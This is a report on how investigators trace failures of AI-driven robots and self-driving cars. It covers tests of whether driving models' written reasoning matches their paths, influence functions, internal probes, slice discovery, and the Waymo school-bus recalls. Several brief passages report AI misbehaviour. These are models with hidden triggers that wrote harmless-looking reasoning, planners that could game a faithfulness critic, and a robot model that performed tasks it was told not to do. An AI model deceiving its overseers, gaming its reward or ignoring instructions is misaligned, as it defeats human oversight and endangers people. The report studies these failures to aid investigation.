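ORION ran on a different data set from the others, and the version of Alpamayo-R1 tested had not been trained with reinforcement learning. Removing the text generally affected ORION and AutoVLA more than changing its meaning did. Alpamayo-1.5, which had been trained with reinforcement learning, responded to meaning much more consistently, but reversing its stated decision moved the path only a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did.

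It is partly desirable for edits to the text to have only a small effect. If the text is "nudge left" and a truck is plainly blocking the left side, the car should ignore the text. The text and the images also normally agree, so either may be enough on its own to produce the same path. An edit that changes the path is therefore good evidence that the text had an influence, but an edit that changes nothing is weaker evidence that it had none.

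The last column of the table avoids this problem because nobody altered the text. In 46% of cases, Alpamayo-1.5's path ended on the side stated in its text, about the rate expected by chance. This figure may understate how often the path matched the text. NVIDIA defines a nudge as a temporary shift, after which the car returns to its place in the lane, but the researchers judged direction by where the path ended. A car that nudged right around a truck on a road curving left could therefore count as contradicting its text. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), which studies how to run such checks while a car is driving, describes the underlying difficulty of comparing text that often refers to things in the scene with a path that is a list of coordinates.

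The path chosen by the driving model AutoVLA matched the direction stated in its text in 89% of cases, and in 187 of 202 cases on a second data set, although the meaning of the text had little effect on the path. The text and path may agree because both depend on the same images and driving instructions, so a high rate of agreement can't show that the stated reason caused the action.

The researchers also took an object that a model had named in its reasoning, erased it from the camera frames along with its shadows and reflections, and ran the model again. They prepared 157 such cases for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. The new reasoning never treated the erased object as still present, so the text did depend on the images. But the path did not always follow the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning switched from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging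 left because of another vehicle, and the path stayed almost the same. The paper does not report how often this happened.

Investigators might also ask a model what it would have done in other circumstances. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 7,285 questions, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. Most questions had only two possible answers. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. The models also had to give the path the car would take in the changed scene, and those that answered the questions well were no better at this than the others. An investigator who wants to know what a car would have done at a red light should edit the frames and run the planner instead of asking the model.

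Developers are trying to train models for faithfulness. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a driving planner trained on about 100,000 scenarios, with one reward for an accurate path and another for reasoning that a second trained model, the critic, scores as faithful. A model can learn to get high scores from the critic without becoming more faithful, so investigators would still have to run the edits themselves. Tampering is another risk, and *Drive the Thoughts* cites research in which models with a hidden trigger acted on it while writing reasoning that looked harmless.

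### What people need to know to fix a robot

Even a true explanation can be useless if it leaves out details that people need. Das and colleagues tested which details matter when people without technical training diagnose a robot's failure. A simulated robot had to carry objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter, and it stopped for one of six reasons. The object could be too far away, too close to other objects, hidden, or missing, or the robot could be lost or have a faulty motor controller.

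The researchers recruited 80 people online and excluded 10 who made no mistakes even without help. The remaining 70 each watched six failures without an explanation, then twelve more under one of five conditions:

| Condition | What participants read if the object was hidden |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing |
| Action | The robot could not find the object |
| Action and history | It had finished scanning but could not find the object |
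| Context | It could not find the object because the object was hidden from view |
| Context and history | It had finished scanning but could not find the object because the object was hidden from view |

After each failure, participants chose a cause and a remedy. The researchers measured how much each person improved between the two rounds. Participants who received explanations with context improved significantly more at identifying causes than those who received no explanation (p = 0.001) or explanations without context (p = 0.014). They also improved more at choosing remedies than those who received no explanation (p = 0.007). Explanations that included the robot's last successful action also led to more improvement on both measures than no explanation. Combining context with this history worked best, and helped most with faults inside the robot, which participants could not see in the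 pictures.

The context amounted to the cause itself, which makes the result less surprising. The useful finding is that naming only the failed action helped so little. "The robot could not find the object" is true but does not point to a repair, like "the robot did not react in time" in the warehouse. *Explainable AI for System Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2020), an earlier version of the study, reports that either type of explanation made its 45 participants significantly more confident about which action had failed. However, those who had read only the failed action chose the right remedy less often than those who also had the context.

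The researchers knew the cause when they wrote these explanations, so all of them were correct. In the 2021 study, they also trained networks on kitchen scenes to write explanations from the robot's internal state, then tested them in an office. The networks produced the right explanation 82% of the time on average. Their errors were believable, such as attributing a failure to an object being too far away when the actual cause was a faulty controller.

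In a second experiment with 41 people, explanations from the best network helped about as much as hand-written ones. The comparison somewhat favors the network, because the researchers had picked it for its performance on the same office scenes. Each group had only 12 to 15 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. It also did not test whether participants would notice a wrong explanation, which an investigator has to do.

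### A logged sentence as evidence

In *Towards Safe, Explainable, and Regulated Autonomous Driving* (2021), Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues propose that automated cars store their explanations alongside their actions. In their example, an automated car and another vehicle collide while both are turning left at a junction without signals or witnesses. The researchers expect the stored explanations to help investigators work out which vehicle made the wrong decision.

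The 2024 paper goes further and suggests that if an empty car hits a child with no witnesses, only an accurate history of actions and explanations would reveal the main cause. This overstates the need for explanations in words. Most of the questions the paper lists for such a crash are whether the car kept to the speed limit, detected the child, braked and stopped afterwards. Investigators can answer those from a log of sensor data, detected objects and actuator commands.

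A logged sentence is best understood as a record of what the model produced at a particular moment. It would seem to satisfy level 4 of IEEE 7001, which requires the reasons behind decisions, even if the sentence had no effect on the decision. It has one advantage over an explanation that a manufacturer commissions after a crash, which is that the model produced it before anyone knew there would be a dispute. If a digital fingerprint shows that nobody has changed it since, nobody shaped it to suit a court case.

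The sentence's mention of a pedestrian who is visible in the frames is fairly good evidence that the network registered her, given how reliably the models' text changed when researchers erased an object. Leaving her out is much weaker evidence that the network missed her. *Alpamayo-R1* tells annotators to include only what is relevant to the decision, so the model may have registered her and not mentioned her.

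Suppose the warehouse robot had run such a model, and its log for the moment when the worker was 3.5 metres away read "continue, the aisle is clear". The ceiling video shows that the aisle was not clear. To find out whether the false sentence contributed to the collision, an engineer could feed the recorded frames back in and replace the sentence with "stop for the person crouching ahead". If the robot then stops, but still drives on when the original sentence is only paraphrased, the text can influence the braking, and the next step is to find out why the model wrote that the aisle was clear. If the robot drives on despite the correction, the engineer has to look for the fault in how the network gets from images to a path.

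This test requires the model, the saved frames and a way to insert text between the reasoning and the plan. An investigator with only the log and the video can show that the sentence was false, but not whether it contributed to the collision.

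## Tracing a failure to training data and internal representations

Suppose engineers find that the warehouse robot hit the worker because its detector gave him a score of 0.6, below the threshold of 0.7. The detector's weights came from training, so the reason for the low score often lies in the training data. The images may have included very few crouching people. Annotators may have labelled some crouching people as background, which would have trained the detector to ignore them. Or the detector may have learned a shortcut, such as looking for an orange vest, because nearly everyone who crouched in the training images wore one. It would then have given a lower score to this worker, who wore a grey jacket.

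Wrong labels often get into large data sets because developers collect examples from the web and leave the labelling to non-experts or simple rules, according to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025). Investigators can test a suspect image by removing it, retraining the network and checking whether the score changes, but doing this separately for a million images would take a million training runs. Influence functions, a technique from 1970s statistics, estimate the result without retraining.

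### How one training example changes a score

The influence of a training example z on an output Q is

influence = −∇Q(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the trained weights and Q could be the worker's score. Reading from the right:

- ∇ℓ(z, θ) is the direction in which the weights would have to move to increase the error on z. Training on z pushes them the opposite way, hence the minus sign.
- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the total training error curves around the trained weights. Where it curves sharply, the other examples hold the weights in place, so multiplying by H⁻¹ shrinks the effect of z.
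- ∇Q(θ) is how much the output changes when the weights move.

The product is the rate at which Q would change if z counted slightly more in training. Engineers estimate the effect of removing z from a set of n examples by multiplying this rate by −1/n.

A toy detector has a single weight θ, which it outputs as the score for every image of a crouching person. Its training set has five such images, and annotators labelled three "person" (1) and two "background" (0). Training minimises the average of (θ − label)², which makes θ the average label, 0.6.

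For one of the mislabelled images, ∇Q is 1, H is 2 and ∇ℓ is 2 × (0.6 − 0) = 1.2. The influence is −1 × ½ × 1.2 = −0.6, so removing the image should raise the score by 0.6 / 5 = 0.12, to 0.72. That would put the worker above the threshold. Retraining on the remaining four images gives 0.75, close to the estimate.

The estimate is worse for larger changes. For removing both mislabelled images, it gives 0.6 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.84, while retraining gives 1. The formula adds the separate effects and does not account for how each removal increases the effect of the next.

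### Cheaper approximations and the retraining check

For a network with 10 million weights, H has 100 trillion entries, which would take up 400 terabytes at 4 bytes each. Developers therefore use shortcuts. LiSSA approximates the product of H⁻¹ and a gradient by repeating a smaller calculation that avoids writing H out. TRAK compresses every gradient into a much shorter list of numbers and replaces H with a small matrix built from those lists. TracIn leaves H out and compares the gradients of the training example and the output at several checkpoints saved during training.

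Large networks also violate the formula's assumptions. *TUCO* (2026), a paper on choosing simulated demonstrations for robots, states that the training error must be smooth and H must be invertible. The derivation also assumes that training reached a minimum. In a large network, many combinations of weights fit the data equally well, so H may have no inverse, and developers often stop training before it reaches a minimum. Adding a small constant to H makes it invertible, but the formula then solves a slightly different problem.

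Engineers can avoid these assumptions by removing the most suspect examples as a group, training a new network and running the recorded frames through it. Because training involves random choices, they need to repeat this several times, and they should compare the results with those from networks trained after removing the same number of examples at random. If the worker's score rises only when the suspect examples are gone, those examples helped to cause the low score.

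### Results on robots and driving software

Influence scores gave mixed results in tests on small simulated systems. In *IF-CPS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained controllers to imitate 100 expert demonstrations for each of six systems, including a pendulum, a small drone and a building's heating. They corrupted 5% to 20% of the demonstrations and checked whether influence scores identified the corrupted ones. In 12 of 24 settings, standard influence functions had an average AUROC of 0.5 or less, which is no better than guessing.

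Their own version did better in most settings. It defines Q as how far the system breaks its safety limits, and accounts for the way an early error grows over later steps. With 10% faulty demonstrations, it scored 1.00 for the pendulum and 0.92 for the heating, compared with 0.63 and 0.50 for the standard method. But each figure averages only three training runs. For the drone, the average was 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.47, which means that two runs ranked the demonstrations almost perfectly and the third got them almost exactly backwards. An investigator usually has just one trained network and could not tell whether its ranking was almost perfect or almost backwards.

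The method has worked better on a real robot arm. In *CUPID* (2025), Agia, Sinha and colleagues trained a network to copy 120 to 160 demonstrations per task, all successful. They ran the robot 25 times, counting each success as +1 and each failure as −1, and estimated how strongly each demonstration had encouraged the actions in those runs. Demonstrations that had encouraged the actions in failed runs got low scores. The researchers then retrained the network on a selection of higher-scoring demonstrations and tested it in another 25 runs.

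In one task, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin into place. Two-thirds of the demonstrations showed the bin being slid, and the rest showed it being picked up. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. Before retraining, the robot always slid the bin and failed every time. After retraining, it succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts.

The demonstrations for another task contained a misleading correlation. The robot had to pull a book from a shelf, either sideways or, if another book lay on top, upwards. When the background was white, the demonstrations usually showed the book being pulled sideways. With that background, the robot often pulled sideways even when another book lay on top, causing the top book to fall, and the robot succeeded in only 44% of attempts. Retraining on the selected demonstrations raised the success rate to 84%. A rival method,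 which looks for differences between successful and failed runs, wrongly singled out the book on top.

The fault was in the mixture of demonstrations. Each demonstration was successful, so someone who inspected them one by one could have found nothing wrong. But the researchers had created the mixtures themselves and were trying to improve a success rate over many attempts, which is an easier target than a single accident. They also note that computing the scores takes about as much computation as training the network, and that the scores may be noisy with few test runs.

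Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PAD*, tested estimates of how valuable synthetic driving examples were to a planner called DiffusionDrive. They sorted the examples into five equal groups by estimated value and retrained the planner without each group in turn. With all five groups, the planner's driving score was 84.31. Leaving out either of the two lowest-rated groups raised the score, by 0.70 and 1.41 points, and leaving out any of the others lowered it, by up to 1.30. The ranking of the groups was therefore nearly right. But each group contained a fifth of the synthetic data, so the test does not show whether the estimated value of any single example was right. The driving score is also an average over many scenes, so it does not show the effect on any one scene.

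### When the data are missing

Ranking the examples in a training set cannot reveal which examples are missing. If the warehouse robot's training set had no pictures of crouching people, the examples ranked most harmful would be whichever others had lowered the worker's score, perhaps pictures of pallets. Removing those pictures might even raise his score, but the robot might then mistake pallets for people.

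Engineers can instead add images of crouching people, retrain and see whether the worker's score rises. If it does, they have a repair, but they have not proved that a gap in the training data caused the failure, because the new images could also outweigh old ones with wrong labels. To find out, they can search the original set for crouching people and check the labels. Agia and colleagues' method can also estimate the benefit of a new example before anyone trains on it.

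Choosing what training data to add is harder when nobody knows what was missing. *CorrectAD* (2025) automates this choice for driving software. A model uses six camera views and the planned path to generate a possible cause of the failure, such as an overcast sky that makes the road markings hard to see. It then converts that cause into a request for data, such as dimly lit scenes with unclear markings. The cause is a guess based on images of the scene, so it may be unrelated to what went wrong inside the planner.

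If the manufacturer did not keep the training set, nobody can compute influence scores or retrain the model without the suspect examples. A company that bought a pretrained model and fine-tuned it on its own recordings can trace a failure only to those recordings. If it has the weights, it can still examine what the network does internally.

### Reading a network's internal signals

A probe, like those Jeon and colleagues trained on driving models, can detect only facts that researchers thought to look for. With a sparse autoencoder, they don't have to choose these facts in advance. This second network learns to rebuild the model's internal signals from a small number of "features" chosen from a large set. Researchers then check when each feature is active and try to work out what it represents, such as a closing gripper or a type of fruit.

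Probes can also predict failures. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) annotated 3,180 robot runs, marking when and how the failures occurred. They then trained a small network to predict the timing and type of failure from the internal signals of two robot models. It raised alarms before failures more often than earlier methods did. On new tasks, it was up to 44% better than a baseline that relied on the most common failure types at including the right type in its top three predictions.

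An investigator could use such a probe to find when the robot's internal state began to resemble those that preceded earlier failures. The probe reads 6,144 numbers per step, or about 25 kilobytes. At ten steps a second, these would need about a thirtieth of the storage of compressed video from eight cameras, so a recorder could easily save them. The prediction would still not identify a cause, because the probe might simply be responding to a cluttered table, where robots often fail, even if the clutter did not contribute to this failure.

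*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) follows a feature all the way back to training data. In a robot model called π0.5, the researchers found a feature that became active when the robot had missed its grasp and was recovering. They searched a large collection of robot recordings for moments when the feature was active, and trained the model again without learning from the actions at those moments, which made up 1.38% of the data. To test for recovery, they closed the robot's gripper by hand before it grasped an object and timed how long it took to reopen. They compared this with leaving out the same amount of data chosen in other ways:

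| Data left out | Average time to reopen | Success in ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 s | 90% |
| Random moments | 4.34 s | 100% |
| Moments chosen by influence (TRAK) | 5.74 s | 100% |
| Moments chosen by the feature | 12.93 s | 100% |

The comparison with random moments makes this good evidence that the selected moments taught the robot to recover. Influence scores found much less of the relevant data. The times are averages of only 15 trials, but the difference is large. A gap in the data could also easily escape notice, since the robot without recovery examples performed perfectly in 20 ordinary trials.

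### Information that is present but not used

A probe can show that a network's internal signals contain a piece of information, but the network may not act on it. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, examined five robot models that take written instructions, and in all five a probe could identify the type of instruction from the internal signals with over 99% accuracy. Yet one of them, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 96% of a set of simulated tasks with no instruction, compared with 100% with the right one. In another set, where the same scene allowed several tasks, removing the instruction cut its success rate from 98% to 12%. The model evidently used the instruction mainly when the scene alone did not determine the task.

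The robot-control model π0.5 did a task in 29 of 30 trials in which it was told not to. If a commercial robot did the same and injured someone, a probe might well find the instruction in its internal signals. The manufacturer could then truthfully argue that the robot had registered the instruction, but this would not explain why the robot did the task anyway.

Grant and colleagues also changed the internal signals of a real arm to test which ones it uses. They recorded signals while the arm put a soft toy in a bowl, then inserted them when it had been told to stack blocks. The arm reached for the toy in 18 of 26 trials. In the reverse experiment, it reached for the blocks in all 26. It switched tasks in only 1 of 48 trials with random signals of the same strength, and in none of 49 with no signals inserted. The recorded signals therefore controlled which task the arm carried out.

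The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. With the inserted signals, the arm reached for the old position in all 50 trials, closing on empty air or picking up the wrong block. The researchers think this explains why such robots often fail when someone moves an object slightly. But the inserted signals came from a scene with the object in its old position, and without them the arm reached for the new position. The signals clearly carry information about position, but the experiment doesn't show that the robot normally ignores where the object is.

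In Jeon and colleagues' simulated driving experiments, altering the signals changed the car's plan in 113 of 181 cases. But only 34 of the 181 cases involved correcting a wrong forecast. In the other 147, the researchers inserted a false forecast of a collision to see whether the plan would change. The results are decent evidence that the plan depends on the forecasts, but much weaker evidence that better forecasts would prevent crashes.

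They also found that removing all the other vehicles from a scene made the simulated cars leave the road more often, although driving should have become easier. The training data consisted mostly of scenes with several vehicles, and the models had apparently come to rely on the other vehicles. The effect shrank with more training data.

None of these studies investigated an accident with a product in use. The robot and bookshelf example comes closest, because a real machine failed, the method traced the failure to its training data, and retraining largely fixed it, but the researchers had deliberately introduced the cause.

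### What a developer can do and an outsider cannot

A developer with white-box access can combine these methods. For the struck worker, the easiest step is to count the crouching people in the training set and check their labels, which requires no influence function. If the set has millions of images, the developer can use influence scores to choose which to look at first. A probe could show whether the network's early layers encoded the presence of a person. If they did, the problem lies in how the later layers used that information. Only retraining tests whether particular data caused the low score, so a developer who claims this should report the retraining results along with the influence scores.

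An outside investigator seldom has the weights, training set, training code and computing power, nearly all of which are needed to compute influence scores. Training a substitute model is a poor alternative. When Xu and colleagues scored the same 208,413 examples for three different planners, the rankings barely agreed, with correlations of 0.03 to 0.11. An investigator who trained a different planner on the manufacturer's own data could therefore blame the wrong examples. Agia and colleagues had better results with obvious faults. Demonstrations they had selected for one network also improved π0, a much larger robot model, probably because clumsy demonstrations harm any network that copies them.

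Outsiders also have trouble checking a manufacturer's analysis. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that in large models the results of such methods are often approximate, sensitive to assumptions and hard to reproduce independently. The manufacturer also chooses the output Q, the approximation and the examples to report. Retraining is easier to supervise because investigators could name the groups of images to leave out, have the manufacturer retrain the detector, and run the recorded frames through each version themselves. They would still have to trust, or find a way to verify, that the manufacturer had left out the right images.

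## Finding similar failures and checking that the repair works

Retraining may confirm that the warehouse robot's low score arose because the training images had too few crouching people, but that explains only one collision. The manufacturer's other robots use the same detector, so a recall has to cover every situation in which they are likely to fail. If the manufacturer defines these situations too narrowly, as "crouching people in grey jackets", its robots may go on hitting people who kneel. With a definition as broad as "anything low and partly hidden", the repaired robots may stop for every pallet.

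The manufacturer also needs the class of similar failures to test the repair. Rerunning the recorded frames can show that the robot would now stop for this worker, but engineers who tuned the repair on those frames would expect that result.

### Grouping the errors

A slice is a group of similar inputs on which a model fails more often than it does overall. Slice discovery methods search for such groups automatically, usually in five steps:

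1. Engineers run the detector on labelled images that it did not train on, and mark every person it missed.
2. A second network turns each image into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that come out similar for images with similar content.
3. A clustering program groups images that have similar embeddings and similar results, so missed people who look alike end up together.
4. Another program describes each group that has a high error rate. If the embedding network learned from captioned pictures, it can embed phrases too, and the program picks the phrase closest to the group, such as "a person crouching beside a rack".
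5. Engineers collect new images that fit the description, along with similar images that do not, and compare the error rates.

The new images in step 5 help rule out coincidence. Suppose the detector misses 2% of people, and the program sorts 5,000 images into 100 groups of 50. If the errors fell at random, about two of the groups would still have an error rate of 8% or more. The new images also show which part of the description matters. If the detector misses 60 of 400 people crouching beside racks but only 8 of 400 standing in the same places, crouching raises the miss rate. If it misses 60 of 400 in both cases, the racks or the lighting are more likely causes.

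Slice discovery misses many weak spots. In *Domino* (2022), Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues tested one such method on 1,235 known slices in photographs, medical images and recordings of brain activity. It identified 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and named the slice exactly in 35% of cases. A manufacturer that runs such a program and finds nothing therefore has little reason to believe that its detector has no weak spots.

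A slice also leaves the cause open, since a gap in the training data and a high threshold could both produce it.

### Searching the fleet's logs

Slice discovery needs labelled images, which someone has to collect. A manufacturer whose products send back their logs can instead search those logs with a query based on the explained incident. For the warehouse robot, the query might be "a person first entered the object list less than 1 metre ahead". This search would find late detections that caused no harm because the person happened to step aside.

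Investigators can search the logs by behaviour or by suspected cause. Searching for late braking finds every event that resembles the collision, whatever the cause. Searching for people who scored between 0.5 and 0.7 finds events that share the suspected cause, including those in which nothing went wrong. Comparing the results helps check the diagnosis. If the logs contain 40 cases of late braking and only 28 involve a score in that range, the other 12 need a different explanation.

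A log search depends on what the product detected, so it would miss a case where a robot drove past a crouching worker without detecting him. To find such cases, engineers can run a larger, slower detector over any saved frames or review the ceiling video.

### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

Waymo's difficulties with school buses show how hard it can be to go from one incident to the whole class of similar failures. When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a hinged stop sign on its left side. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on September 22, 2025, in which a Waymo car with no safety operator inside came out of a side street towards the right side of a bus that had its lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children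 who were getting off, and then past the stop arm on the other side.

When NHTSA opened an inquiry on October 17, it had only this incident on file and had learned of it from a media report. But Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA considered it very likely that there had been similar incidents.

In *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, ConsumerAffairs quotes Waymo's first explanation, that the car approached from an angle at which the flashing lights and stop sign "were not visible". If that is right, the repair would need to cover approaches from the side, and the cars would have to learn to wait for a stopped school bus even when they cannot see its signals.

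When Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 cars in December, it gave a different account. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had a feature that kept them from obstructing "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

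This account explains the cause of the failure, although Waymo put it under the description of the defect and left the form's field for the cause blank. It identifies the part of the software that changed, the older feature that reacted badly to the change, and the release that combined them. Engineers can check the account by replaying the encounters with the old prediction method or with the feature switched off. The car should stay where it is in either case, because the account implies that the failure required both the new method and the feature. It does not explain why the new predictions were wrong or why Waymo's pre-release tests missed the problem.

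The engineers found the fault in October through a fleet-log search by behaviour, while analysing a rise in the rate at which cars passed buses with the stop arm out. The earliest event they traced to the fault was on September 22, the same day as the Atlanta incident. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then carried on, and Waymo's own monitoring detected the event. The filing gives no location, so it is unclear whether this was the Atlanta incident. The filing also does not mention an obstructed view.

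### A repair as a test of the diagnosis

Waymo installed the repair between November 5 and November 17, 2025. The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus with active signals. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its recent fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

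A repair tests the diagnosis behind it. If the diagnosis is correct and complete, and the repair does what the engineers intended, the failures should stop. If they do, that supports the diagnosis, though less strongly when the update changed several things at once. Waymo's release also contained "other enhancements" to how the cars behave around stopped school buses, so even if the failures had stopped completely, that would not have proved that the priority rule caused them.

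Some evidence fit the diagnosis poorly even before the repair. Waymo connected 12 citations to the fault, all between September 25 and November 14, while Austin's school district had documented at least 19 violations by the time of the recall. Some of the remaining violations may not have led to citations, but Waymo's account does not explain them. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If any of those happened before the August release, that release cannot have caused them.

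Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that five more violations took place in Austin in November, after what the district understood to be a software fix. These are weak evidence against the repair, because Waymo was still installing the fix until November 17, so the cars involved may not have had it. Later violations are stronger evidence, since a district spokesperson told Blad that they had continued after the recall. Austin had documented 23 violations by late January.

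A car might pass a bus after the repair for several reasons, and its log would distinguish most of them:

| Possible reason | What the log would contain |
|---|---|
| The car still had the old software | A version number from before the repair |
| The repair was incomplete | The new version, and a conclusion that the car was obstructing a priority vehicle |
| The car did not recognise the signals | The new version, and no active signals among the detected objects |
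| The update introduced a new fault | A decision that the old software does not make when engineers replay the same recording |
| A person told the car to go | A message from a remote assistant |

In a letter dated December 3, 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo to provide, for each incident, the exact software version, the paths the car had planned and predicted, any video of remote assistance, and a brief explanation of the car's decision (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

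Waymo seems to have been looking beyond its original diagnosis. In a statement to FOX 7 Austin (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*), the company mentioned working with the district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". Such data would help a car recognise a bus's signals, but it is not obvious how they would help when a car recognises the signals and drives on to get out of the way.

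### The wrong answer from Michigan

On January 12, 2026, at about 7:55 in the morning, a school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and it had two stop arms out. The weather was clear. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the next moments from video:

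1. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane next to it.
3. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed the bus, in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
5. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
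6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

The car stopped for a school bus, then drove on too early after a person had wrongly told it that the signals were off. Footage from a camera on the bus would look just like the fault in the recall, in which a car also stopped and then drove on too early. Anyone who counted the incident as another case of that fault could end up reworking the priority rule when the problem lay elsewhere.

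Engineers could rerun the encounter in simulation with "Yes" in place of "No", just as they would correct the output of a stage in a modular system. If the car waited, the wrong answer was necessary for this violation. They would still have to find out why the car sent the question. Its cameras may not have given it a clear view of the signals. It may have recognised them but sent the question anyway, under a rule that requires confirmation. Or the old tendency to clear the path for the bus may have prompted the question, in which case the fault that led to the recall contributed to the violation.

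No analysis of the car's software can explain why the assistant answered "No". The picture may have been small or delayed, and strobing lights can look switched off in a still image because they are dark for part of each cycle. Four vehicles had just driven past the bus, so the assistant may have thought it was not loading. The assistant may also have been rushed or misread the question. To determine which explanation is right, investigators need a recording of the assistant's screen and an interview with the assistant, much as they needed the phone records and the video from inside the car in Tempe.

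The similar failures to look for are also different. They are the times when a person gave a car the wrong answer to this question. Waymo could find them by comparing past answers with frames the cars recorded from closer up, then check whether the errors cluster around certain camera views, lighting conditions or assistants. Possible repairs include better video, a second opinion, and a rule that a car must not move while its own cameras show a stop arm, whatever the assistant's answer.

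The NTSB is investigating this incident together with the others in Austin, including one on January 14 that involved a bus on a special-needs route. Its inquiry was still open in November 2026. The NTSB has released only preliminary facts and has not yet determined a probable cause.

### Whether the recall worked

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo cars to determine whether a recall had fixed the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete. The agency will also try to find out what caused these later incidents.

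Those later incidents are strong evidence that the diagnosis or the repair was incomplete, but the repair may still have helped. The faulty release had been on most of the fleet for only about nine weeks when Waymo finished replacing it. By the time the query opened, the repaired software had been in use for roughly 35 weeks of school. If NHTSA counted incidents over that whole period, it would have counted more after the repair than before it even if the weekly number had fallen by two-thirds.

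To calculate an incident rate, outsiders would need the number of incidents and the number of times the cars met a stopped school bus. In its December letter, the agency asked Waymo how many times each car had met one. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the public version of the query withholds the total number of incidents as confidential.

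Without those figures, people have reached opposite conclusions about Waymo's cars. The company has maintained that they handle school buses better than human drivers do. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman estimates that their record is perhaps ten times worse, though he calls this a back-of-the-envelope analysis. He also counts two failed fixes and asks how anyone outside the company could tell whether the next one has worked.

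Waymo told Reuters that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if it is detected. Austin has had cameras on all 519 of its school buses since 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, but Koopman points out that the reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to be watching. The cameras also have little to record during the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

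A better test would count encounters. If a car fails with probability p each time it meets a stopped school bus, the chance of no failures in n encounters is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails in 1 of every 1,000 encounters on average, the chance that it gets through 3,000 encounters without a failure is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Seeing no failures in 3,000 encounters would therefore be good evidence that the true rate is lower. In January, Waymo's chief safety officer spoke of "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", so the company could collect that many within a week or so.

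The encounters are difficult to check. If Waymo looks for violations by searching its logs for active bus signals, it will miss every case in which the car failed to recognise the signals. The encounters also have to include enough difficult ones. A car that always waits for a bus directly ahead may still drive around one that it meets from a side street, as in Atlanta, and a few such failures could go unnoticed among thousands of easy encounters.

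### Causes and behaviour in other recalls

The school bus filing contains more of an explanation than other recalls of automated driving software in 2026:

| Recall | Behaviour | Cause given | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, school buses (December 2025) | Stops or slows, then drives on while the signals are active | New predictions made the car conclude that it was obstructing a priority vehicle | Staying still takes priority |
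| Waymo, flooded roads (May 2026) | Slows for floodwater on faster roads but does not stop | None | Cars keep away from places and times with a high risk of flooding |
| Waymo, freeway construction zones (July 2026) | Enters the zones and drives through them at speed | Wrong priorities "and/or" failure to recognise the zone | Better recognition, new priorities and lower speeds |
| Avride, lane changes (August 2026) | Moves sideways without leaving enough room for a vehicle in the next lane | "Scenario-dependent constraints" | Limits on sideways manoeuvres |

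The flooding recall followed an incident on April 20, when an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected the water and drove on at reduced speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) leaves the cause blank, and its phrase "may slow but not stop" describes only what the car did. Because the car had detected the water, the fault must have come later, perhaps in how the software judged depth or in what it was designed to do when unsure.

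Waymo's interim remedy used weather-related restrictions and map changes to keep its cars away from likely floods. It required no diagnosis of the failure, but it worked only if Waymo could predict where the water would be. In May, two Waymo cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta after a rainstorm, and the company paused its service in six cities, according to Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. Restricting operations was a sensible first response because engineers can do it on the day of an incident, but the restrictions had not covered every situation in which the cars could fail.

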